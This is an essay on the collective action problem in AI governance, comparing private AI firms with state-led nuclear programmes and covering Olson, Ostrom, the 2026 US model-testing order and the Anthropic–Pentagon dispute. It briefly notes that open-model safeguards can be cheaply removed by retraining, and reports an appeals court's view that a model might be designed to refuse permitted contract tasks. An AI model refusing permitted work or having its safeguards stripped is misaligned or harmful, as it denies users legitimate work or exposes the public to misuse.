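# The collective action problem in AI governance when private firms lead government in capability

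## The argument and the ideas it uses

The collective action problem in AI governance is the difficulty of limiting AI's shared risks when each company building it gains by pressing ahead. A handful of competing firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI systems. By contrast, governments built the first nuclear weapons and controlled the materials, the laboratories and the people with the knowledge. According to the literature, a technology led by companies may be harder to govern than one led by states because companies compete for customers, investors and staff, so none can easily slow down alone, and none has the authority to make them all slow down.

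In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the part of the argument that concerns companies. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would without rivals. This is a collective action problem among companies only if they would like to build safer systems and competition prevents it. If they are content with the risk because it falls on other people, the conflict is between the companies and the public, and cooperation among companies would not solve it. Askell and her co-authors believed that many companies did want lower risk.

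Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison brought the comparison with nuclear weapons to a wide audience. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they pointed out that governments led the development of nuclear technology, while private companies drive AI. They described those companies as locked in a "gladiatorial struggle" and expected them to give too little weight to national interests.

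In *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (Just Security, 2023), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, named three obstacles to regulating AI. Power over AI has moved from public to private hands, in basic research as well as in products. Most states hesitate to regulate firmly because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. And the global processes that might coordinate states cope badly with collective action problems, as the climate crisis shows. The tragedy of the title is that those who could do most to regulate AI have little wish to, while those who most want it regulated can do little.

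From these and similar writings one can assemble an argument with six premises:

1. Private firms lead government in AI capability. They are better at building and understanding advanced systems, although governments keep legal authority over them.
2. Government leadership made nuclear technology easier to control.
3. Competition stops a firm from holding back alone.
4. Firms cannot easily bind one another to hold back together.
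5. Companies have seldom solved shared problems by themselves.
6. Firms can weaken the rules that would solve the problem for them.

Therefore AI governance faces a harder collective action problem than nuclear governance did.

The conclusion compares AI with nuclear weapons, so it depends on the premise about nuclear weapons as much as on the claims about companies. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, put information, materials and staff under official control. But states still raced each other. Kissinger and Allison write that the American and Soviet arsenals, at their heights, included more than 60,000 weapons. State leadership kept the number of parties small, and each could command everyone inside its own borders. A country with a private AI industry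 has to solve one collective action problem among its firms and another with foreign governments.

Private leadership is also only one of the ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison named two more. AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it the way they counted missiles, and it advances too fast for lengthy negotiations. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with many civilian uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Kissinger and Allison's list and concludes that the differences together make AI arms control hard. Neither pair separates out how much of the difficulty comes from private ownership. Some of it would remain even if a government had a monopoly on AI, because stolen software can be copied within hours.

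The claims about companies are also in tension. If competition alone keeps firms from slowing down, they should welcome a law that slows all of them equally, since they want to slow down but cannot arrange it themselves. Yet according to the last premise, they weaken such laws. Both claims can hold if firms disagree with one another, or if each wants a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself. Chesterman suspected that the largest companies call for regulation at least partly in the hope that friendly rules will secure their position and raise competitors' costs.

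Chesterman stresses that states are reluctant to regulate AI companies, but the six premises don't include this reluctance. A government that fears losing its AI industry to another country may leave companies alone even if none of them lobby it.

### The basic concepts

In a collective action problem, each party does better by acting for itself, but when all do so, they end up worse off than if all had held back or contributed. At a seated concert, one person who stands up gets a better view. If everyone stands, nobody sees any better than before, and everyone is less comfortable.

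Many collective action problems concern a public good, which is a benefit, such as street lighting, that nobody can keep from anyone else and that one person's use does not reduce. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish public goods from "common" goods such as ocean fish, which are open to all but which each catch depletes, and from "club" goods such as satellite networks, whose owners can shut people out. A low risk of world war is a public good, and so is a low risk of an AI catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the whole cost of the safety it pays for but captures only part of the benefit.

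The rest of the benefit is an externality, a good or bad effect of an action on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues use the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. A driver who learns of the fault can buy from another manufacturer next time, but a pedestrian has no such influence over the manufacturer. A free rider is a party that enjoys a shared benefit without contributing its share, such as a flatmate who cooks in a clean kitchen but never cleans it.

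Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two village shops would both like to close on Sundays. If only one opens, it takes some of the other's trade. If both open, they share the same trade over seven days instead of six and pay extra wages. Each shop does better by opening (defecting) whatever the other does, though both would rather stay shut together (cooperate) than both open.

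Now suppose two people want to move a heavy sofa. Lifting is worthwhile only if the other person lifts too. This is an assurance game, in which cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. The sofa movers need only trust each other to lift. The shopkeepers, who are in a prisoner's dilemma, need a penalty or a law, because a shopkeeper who is sure the other shop will close has even more reason to open. If AI firms are in an assurance game, credible promises and some way of checking them might be enough, but they would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

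Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: high trust, large shared gains if they cooperate, large shared losses if nobody does, little harm to a firm that cooperates when others don't, and little benefit to a firm that doesn't cooperate when others do. If these conditions improve enough, they can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may matter less than their analysis assumes, because latecomers can use the leader's research and enter the market knowing more about it. In that case, firms would gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners on safety to achieve it.

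### Olson on small groups and concentrated interests

The economist Mancur Olson supplied much of the theory behind the claims about companies. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) challenged the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. If a shared benefit is worth V to a group and costs C, a member who receives a fraction F of the benefit will pay for it alone only if F × V is greater than C. In his entry on collective action in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008), Olson notes that when members share equally, each receives a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million.

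Suppose a tariff would bring $20 million to an industry of ten equal firms and would take $1 million of lobbying to win. Any one firm could pay for the whole campaign and still profit, since its share is worth $2 million. If the same tariff costs a million shoppers $20 each, no shopper has reason to spend an afternoon fighting it. This is why small, concentrated interests often beat large, diffuse ones.

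Olson used this logic to sort groups into three kinds. A "privileged" group has at least one member who would gain by providing the collective good alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for members to notice who contributes. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and it will act only under compulsion or with selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that reach individuals according to whether they contribute. A trade union uses a selective incentive when it makes membership a condition of employment.

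The frontier firms, the companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable that exist, look like an intermediate group. Olson thought such a group may or may not provide itself with a shared good. Anyone who cites him for the stronger claim that rivals cannot restrain themselves together has misread him. There could also be a privileged actor. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own benefit and so protect others who contribute nothing, though they warn that uncoordinated moves by great powers could also intensify a race.

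Olson's book makes a less famous distinction, between "exclusive" and "inclusive" groups, that matters more for AI. Firms that agree to restrict output to raise prices form an exclusive group. Every extra sale by a firm outside the agreement is a sale lost to those inside, so the agreement usually needs every firm in the market, and any one of them can wreck it or demand better terms for joining. When the same firms lobby for a lower tax, they form an inclusive group. One firm's gain takes nothing from another's, so they welcome every ally and can manage without firms that don't join. Olson insisted that the difference lies in the group's aim, not its members.

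An agreement to slow AI development resembles the output restriction, because a firm that refuses can take customers and staff from those that comply. A campaign against a safety law resembles the campaign for lower taxes. The same few companies could therefore fail at joint restraint and succeed at joint lobbying, even if their number, wealth and character stayed the same. Competition law makes joint restraint harder still, because fear of enforcement can deter rivals from cooperating even on safety, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security.

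Olson had figures to support the lobbying half of the argument. In an official index of organisations and individuals registered under American lobbying laws in the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. People who invoke Olson tend to leave out the limit he set on this argument, which is that business as a whole is a latent group and had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. A single industry is strong where it is the only organised party. By that reasoning, AI firms should do best on technical clauses that few outsiders follow, and worse once unions, professions and voters take up the subject.

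### Ostrom on people who govern themselves

In the best-known pessimistic case about shared resources, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that each user of an open pasture or fishery ignores the costs that fall on the others, and together they ruin it. He saw only two solutions, state control or private ownership. Ostrom and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons*, replied that such tragedies do occur but that people have organised themselves to manage shared resources for thousands of years.

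Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, had already gathered the evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied mountain meadows in the Swiss village of Törbel, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems around Valencia and in the Philippines, all of which their users had run for generations. She asked how each community had solved three problems: who takes the trouble to write rules, why people follow them, and who watches for cheats.

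In the cases that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource and where it ended. The rules fitted local conditions, and most of the people who lived under them could help change them. Users, or monitors who answered to them, kept watch, and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. Users could settle disputes at little expense, and outside authorities respected their right to organise. Larger systems were organised as small units within bigger ones. Laboratory work is consistent with these findings. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reported that isolated, anonymous participants take too much from a shared pool, and that letting them talk reduces the damage, contrary to what game theory predicts.

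Ostrom's findings apply only partly to AI firms. There are few such firms, which makes it easier to know who belongs to the group. Monitoring is harder, since a herder can count a neighbour's cows but a company cannot see a rival's training runs. The deeper difference is in who suffers. Herders who overgraze a meadow starve their own animals, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people outside the industry, who would have no voice in an agreement among its members. Ostrom's work shows that self-government is possible, but it gives much less reason to expect it among AI firms.

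### How contributions add up

The difficulty of a shared problem also depends on how individual efforts combine, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in a 1983 article. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts that n parties put into safety.

In a total-effort problem, the level of protection is the sum of every party's effort, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Clean air in a city is an example, because each person who drives less helps a little. Each party stops contributing when more effort is no longer worth it for that party, even though it would still be worth it for the group.

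In a weakest-link problem, protection equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall, and everyone floods if the sea rises above the lowest stretch. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest of their neighbours' stretches, but each has good reason to match the others, much as in the assurance game.

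In a best-shot problem, only the largest contribution, max(x₁, …, xₙ), counts. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries firing at a single incoming warhead, where one hit is enough. Everyone is tempted to leave the job to the most capable party. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in the public good was milder in weakest-link problems than in total-effort problems, and worse in best-shot problems.

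AI risks come in all of these forms. Gradual harms, such as a flood of machine-made text and images that erodes trust in what people read, resemble total-effort problems, since each firm adds its share. Catastrophic accident or misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer or one badly guarded laboratory may be enough to cause it. One reason is that, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), little can stop a model's spread once its developer releases it openly, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with extra training. Even companies that invest heavily in safety can therefore offer governments few assurances. Safety research is a best-shot problem, because one reliable method, once published, is available to every developer, but getting every developer to use it is again a weakest-link problem.

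The island comparison makes the AI problem look easier than it is in one respect. A landowner who neglects the wall saves some labour but floods along with everyone else, whereas an AI firm that neglects safety may win the market before anything goes wrong. Weakest-link risk therefore does not guarantee an assurance game, in which cooperation is easier. Whether firms are in one depends on how heavily they weigh winning the market against a disaster, and on how likely they think the disaster is.

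### Three families of solution

In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum (2021) reviewed the scattered literature on AI using older social science on collective action. They note that cooperation is easier when individual and collective interests converge, as when developers settle on a common technical platform, than when they diverge. In their view, an AI race might bring useful systems sooner, but it becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safety.

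They sort the remedies into government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. The six-premise argument amounts to a claim that all three work badly when companies lead. Regulation fails if companies can weaken it. Markets would protect the public if customers could recognise unsafe AI and refuse to buy it, but Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge such complex systems, and bystanders are not customers. Self-organisation fails if rival companies cannot hold one another to agreements and have a poor record of trying.

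De Neufville and Baum reach the milder conclusion that each kind of remedy can help with some AI problems but none covers them all, and that combining remedies at different scales may work better than searching for one decisive fix. Remedies can also make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests would let rivals check on one another, as the herders of Törbel could by looking over the fence.

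## What it means for private firms to lead government

A company could lead a government in at least five ways. It could have more money and computing power, build better models, employ more of the experts, know more about what the models can do, or hold more legal authority. AI companies are far ahead in money, models and staff, and usually ahead in knowledge, but they are not ahead in legal authority. Treating these as a single lead makes the first premise, that firms lead government, look stronger than it is, because a government could close some of the gaps by spending more or passing a law.

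### Money, computing power, models and staff

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The US government's civilian budget for AI research was roughly $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s.

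The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the companies spend much of their money on data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon spends some of its on warehouses. The gap is also partly a political choice. The US government spends around $7 trillion a year and could buy as many chips as any company if Congress approved the money, as it did for the Manhattan Project.

Companies own most of the specialised hardware too. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 machines and found that companies' share of their total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The most powerful public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of the largest known private one, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The US government uses El Capitan mainly for nuclear weapons work. The data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's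 AI supercomputing, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is large.

Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026). That figure covers all notable models, and companies' share of the most capable ones is effectively 100%.

AI experts have moved to industry for its money and computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Governments that want to test models have to recruit from the same pool. The two best-known government testing bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute has had a budget of about £66 million a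 year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is much smaller, and Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

These budgets are small compared with the companies' spending, but they can still be useful because testing a model costs far less than building one. A hundred good researchers can learn a great deal about a model that cost billions of dollars, if they have access to it.

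### Who knows what a model can do

A government that wants to restrict dangerous models has to find out which ones are dangerous. The developer finds out first, because it trains the model and can test it for weeks or months before outsiders know it exists. Officials need access to check for themselves, and before release they usually get it from the developer. That gives the developer a say in which version they see, for how long, and with which safeguards turned off.

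The arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, followed this pattern. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. Soon afterwards, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The officials acted quickly, but they relied on information that Anthropic had chosen to give them.

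European officials were further behind. According to PPC Land (2026), the European Commission confirmed only on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. By then, people in Brussels had been worried about the model for nearly two months.

Kim points out that developers do not fully understand their own systems either; they build a larger model, observe what it can do, and adjust. So even a regulator with everything in the company's files would lack some of the facts it needs. On a few subjects, officials probably know more than the companies do. For example, an intelligence agency that carries out and defends against cyberattacks has a better idea of which abilities would matter to a hostile state, and it has good reasons not to tell a software company.

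### The American testing framework

The US government has tried to narrow the knowledge gap by getting AI firms to agree to let it test their models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

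A broader plan followed on 2 June, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers. Under this framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it next.

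The order allows for up to 30 days of government access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. News reports generally described this as the month before public release, which may come later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

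Companies take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or government clearance before release. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered model.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both reports can be right if officials shared a draft but withheld the final text. The framework is not classified, but officials planned to share its details only with participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions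 cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials also told CAISI, the existing testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while the agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

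The framework may therefore narrow the knowledge gap with the companies for only a few security officials. Independent researchers, other companies and allied governments cannot tell whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

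Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. The government and Anthropic were already in court over their dispute.

### Legal authority and the Pentagon dispute

A company cannot make laws, however large its lead over government in AI capability, and it must obey the governments where it operates. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest test so far of how much control this legal authority gives a government over a company that leads it in capability.

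In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

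On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

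Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that it would likely lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

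Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misused a procurement law that Congress passed to guard against sabotage by adversaries. That law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

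The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite side on 25 September. It upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found no real basis for fearing sabotage, noting that Anthropic cannot see or change a model after delivery and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use.

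On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it may not enforce the wider boycott.

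A government that had no comparable model thus put billions of dollars of a leading company's revenue at risk within days. The courts limited this power, and Anthropic's capability lead did little to protect the company. Competition between the companies gave the Pentagon more leverage. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

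The government still needed Anthropic's models. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting as the threats, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it. In April, while the lawsuits continued, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports indicated that the NSA had begun using it. Officials can punish a company that is ahead of them, but they lose access to its best models if they drive it away.

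The case is less encouraging for people who want governments to make AI safer, because the Pentagon used its power to remove a company's restrictions rather than impose new ones. Hegseth had a reasonable argument that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government. But the dispute shows that a state's power over companies helps reduce a shared risk only when those in charge want to reduce it.

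### Whether governing requires leading

Kim argues that governments can set the terms for a technology without building it, and offers genetically modified crops as a model. When these crops reached farms in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to show that a product was safe before it was sold. They did this without setting up rival biotechnology programmes. Biotechnology companies kept their scientific lead, but governments set some of the limits on how the technology was used.

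The example suggests that the knowledge gap depends partly on the law. A crop developer that must prove its product safe has to hand over its data. The June order does not require American AI developers to do the same, so officials have to negotiate for access. A law that required disclosure would make officials less dependent on the companies' goodwill, although they would still need experts to interpret the data.

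Kim accepts that AI is harder to govern than crops, because nobody knows what the technology will become. Approval before sale works when most of the danger comes with sale, but an AI model can also do damage before its developer releases it, for example if someone steals it or if it behaves badly while the company is using it internally. Officials who wait for a product to reach the market could be too late, which is an argument for giving them access during development.

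In a 2018 talk, several years before joining the British government's AI testing body, Jade Leung argued that companies should lead in governing AI, at least at the start. Leung said that states make rules slowly and write them as if the technology will not change. Governments also lack technical expertise, so they tend to clamp down out of fear or act too late. AI companies can see where the technology is heading, and they already work across borders, while a state's authority largely ends at its own.

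Leung argued that even a company interested only in profit has reasons to reduce the harm it causes. If it behaves well early on, it may avoid clumsier regulation later. If it offends the public, it may lose customers and employees. It also needs a stable world in which to sell its products. Leung's precedents included DNA synthesis companies, which began screening orders for dangerous uses before the US government made screening its policy.

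The first of these incentives, heading off regulation, depends on the states that Leung considered ill-equipped. It only works if a company believes that regulation is coming and will hurt, so the weaker governments look, the less reason the company has to behave well. Public pressure is uneven, as Leung acknowledged when answering questions, because some companies care about their reputation while others don't and can get away with it. Companies also need a stable world, but each can free-ride on the efforts of others to preserve it.

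Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon attempted the kind of leadership Leung had in mind. The company knew its model's weaknesses and wrote rules for uses that it believed the law did not yet adequately address. But the rules were only contract terms and did not bind any other supplier. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

Leung wanted companies to design the early rules, with the public involved and able to hold them to account. But Leung also said that companies cannot pass laws, and that outside organisations are often better placed to check whether companies comply. The companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them closely, as the White House did over its testing framework. But the White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether the consultation improved it or merely made it more convenient for the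 companies.

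## How governments controlled nuclear technology, and where they failed

American officials who want to test an AI model before its release have to ask the developer. In the 1940s, the US government didn't have to ask anyone for access to the atomic bomb, because it had paid for the bomb, owned the factories and decided who could know about them. Government ownership made nuclear technology easier to control, but governments also used their control to build tens of thousands of weapons. The technology was also easier to control because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to count.

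### The Manhattan Project and its contractors

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed over 100,000 people at its height. The army ran it, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

Private companies did much of the work. The firms in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Commission, Contract Files* include General Electric, Monsanto, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium, and told its executives that no other company could do the job. According to *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, they hesitated because reactors were far outside the company's experience and its engineers thought that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. It took a call from President Roosevelt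 to win over DuPont's president, according to the Nuclear Museum.

DuPont insisted on full control of the engineering, and the university scientists took a subordinate role. But the company accepted only a one-dollar fee and protection against losses, and it left every patent to the government. Critics had called DuPont a merchant of death after the First World War, and its managers did not want to profit from another war. When the Second World War ended, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement and turned down the secretary of war's plea to stay.

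Private firms therefore led the government in one important capability even then. Groves did not think the army could get its plutonium plants without DuPont. The government's advantage was that it owned the plants, the patents and the plutonium, and was the only possible customer. DuPont and Union Carbide had no reason to race each other to a bomb that neither could sell. AI companies have millions of other customers, and the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was a small part of the company's business. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to own the systems or buy most of what they produce, but it would not need better engineers than the companies have.

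Secrecy worked less well than ownership. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and finds that scholars disagree about the lesson. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, so the leading project could not count on having spare time for safety work at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm, because it prevents open debate inside a government and damages the trust that cooperation needs. Katja Grace takes a slightly more favorable view of the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep fission research quiet before the war, which had limited success but probably made other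 physicists more aware of what their work could lead to.

### Keeping the material and the knowledge in state hands

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* replaced the U.S. army's wartime control of nuclear technology with permanent civilian control. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the president, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country. Anyone who already had some would be compensated, and after 60 days it was illegal to keep any without permission. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, but smaller research facilities could stay in private hands.

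Only the Commission could make atomic weapons, unless the president authorised the armed forces to do so. The president had to renew consent for production at least once a year. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making bombs or fissionable material, and required inventors to report them within 60 days. It defined "restricted data" to cover all information on making atomic weapons, whoever had produced it. A person who passed on this data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

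Lawyers later called this information "born secret" because no official had to classify it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the doctrine as a precedent for limiting the spread of dangerous AI research, but it is a weak one. In the doctrine's best-known test, in 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Secrecy would be even harder to enforce for AI, because researchers have openly published many of its basic methods for decades.

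Even the 1946 Act listed stronger competition in private enterprise among its aims, and it let firms run the Commission's plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and to own the fuel in 1964, but the government kept control of weapons.

### Why states could make nuclear treaties work

State ownership of nuclear weapons helped with treaties because the governments that signed them could order their own laboratories to comply. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. No company could move its tests abroad or sue to continue them.

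There was also no commercial market for warheads, so a government that stopped building them gave up security and prestige but no sales. Companies that made bombers and missiles did profit from the arms race, and President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the political influence of the "military-industrial complex". But those companies depended on government orders and could not keep building without them.

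Treaties would have been much less useful without a way to check compliance, and checking depended more on the nuclear material than on who owned it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes its safeguards. The agency keeps accounts of the nuclear material in a country, monitors it between visits with seals and cameras, and sends inspectors both on schedule and at short notice. In countries that have accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also check the designs of nuclear facilities and take environmental samples.

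Physical measurements also helped verify limits on missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount how experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Neither side had to open a missile or explain how it worked.

The most ambitious agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara had expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. The United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, began to work together to prevent this. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear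 technology and a vaguer promise of disarmament. Only four of McNamara's eight ever built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty was not the only reason, because American military protection gave Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons, but McNamara's forecast suggests that nuclear weapons could have spread much further.

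### Where state control failed

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists wrote in the spring of 1946, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the two sides never agreed. Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame a mixture of Cold War tension, fears about national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. The talks failed even though only a few governments mattered and each fully controlled its own nuclear programme.

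Government ownership removed competition between firms, but competition between states was enough to produce a dangerous arms race. The superpowers faced a collective action problem because each felt safer with more weapons whatever the other did, so both spent heavily on a stand-off. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. About 12,000 remain, and Russia and the United States own nearly nine tenths of them. New START, the last treaty that limited those two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

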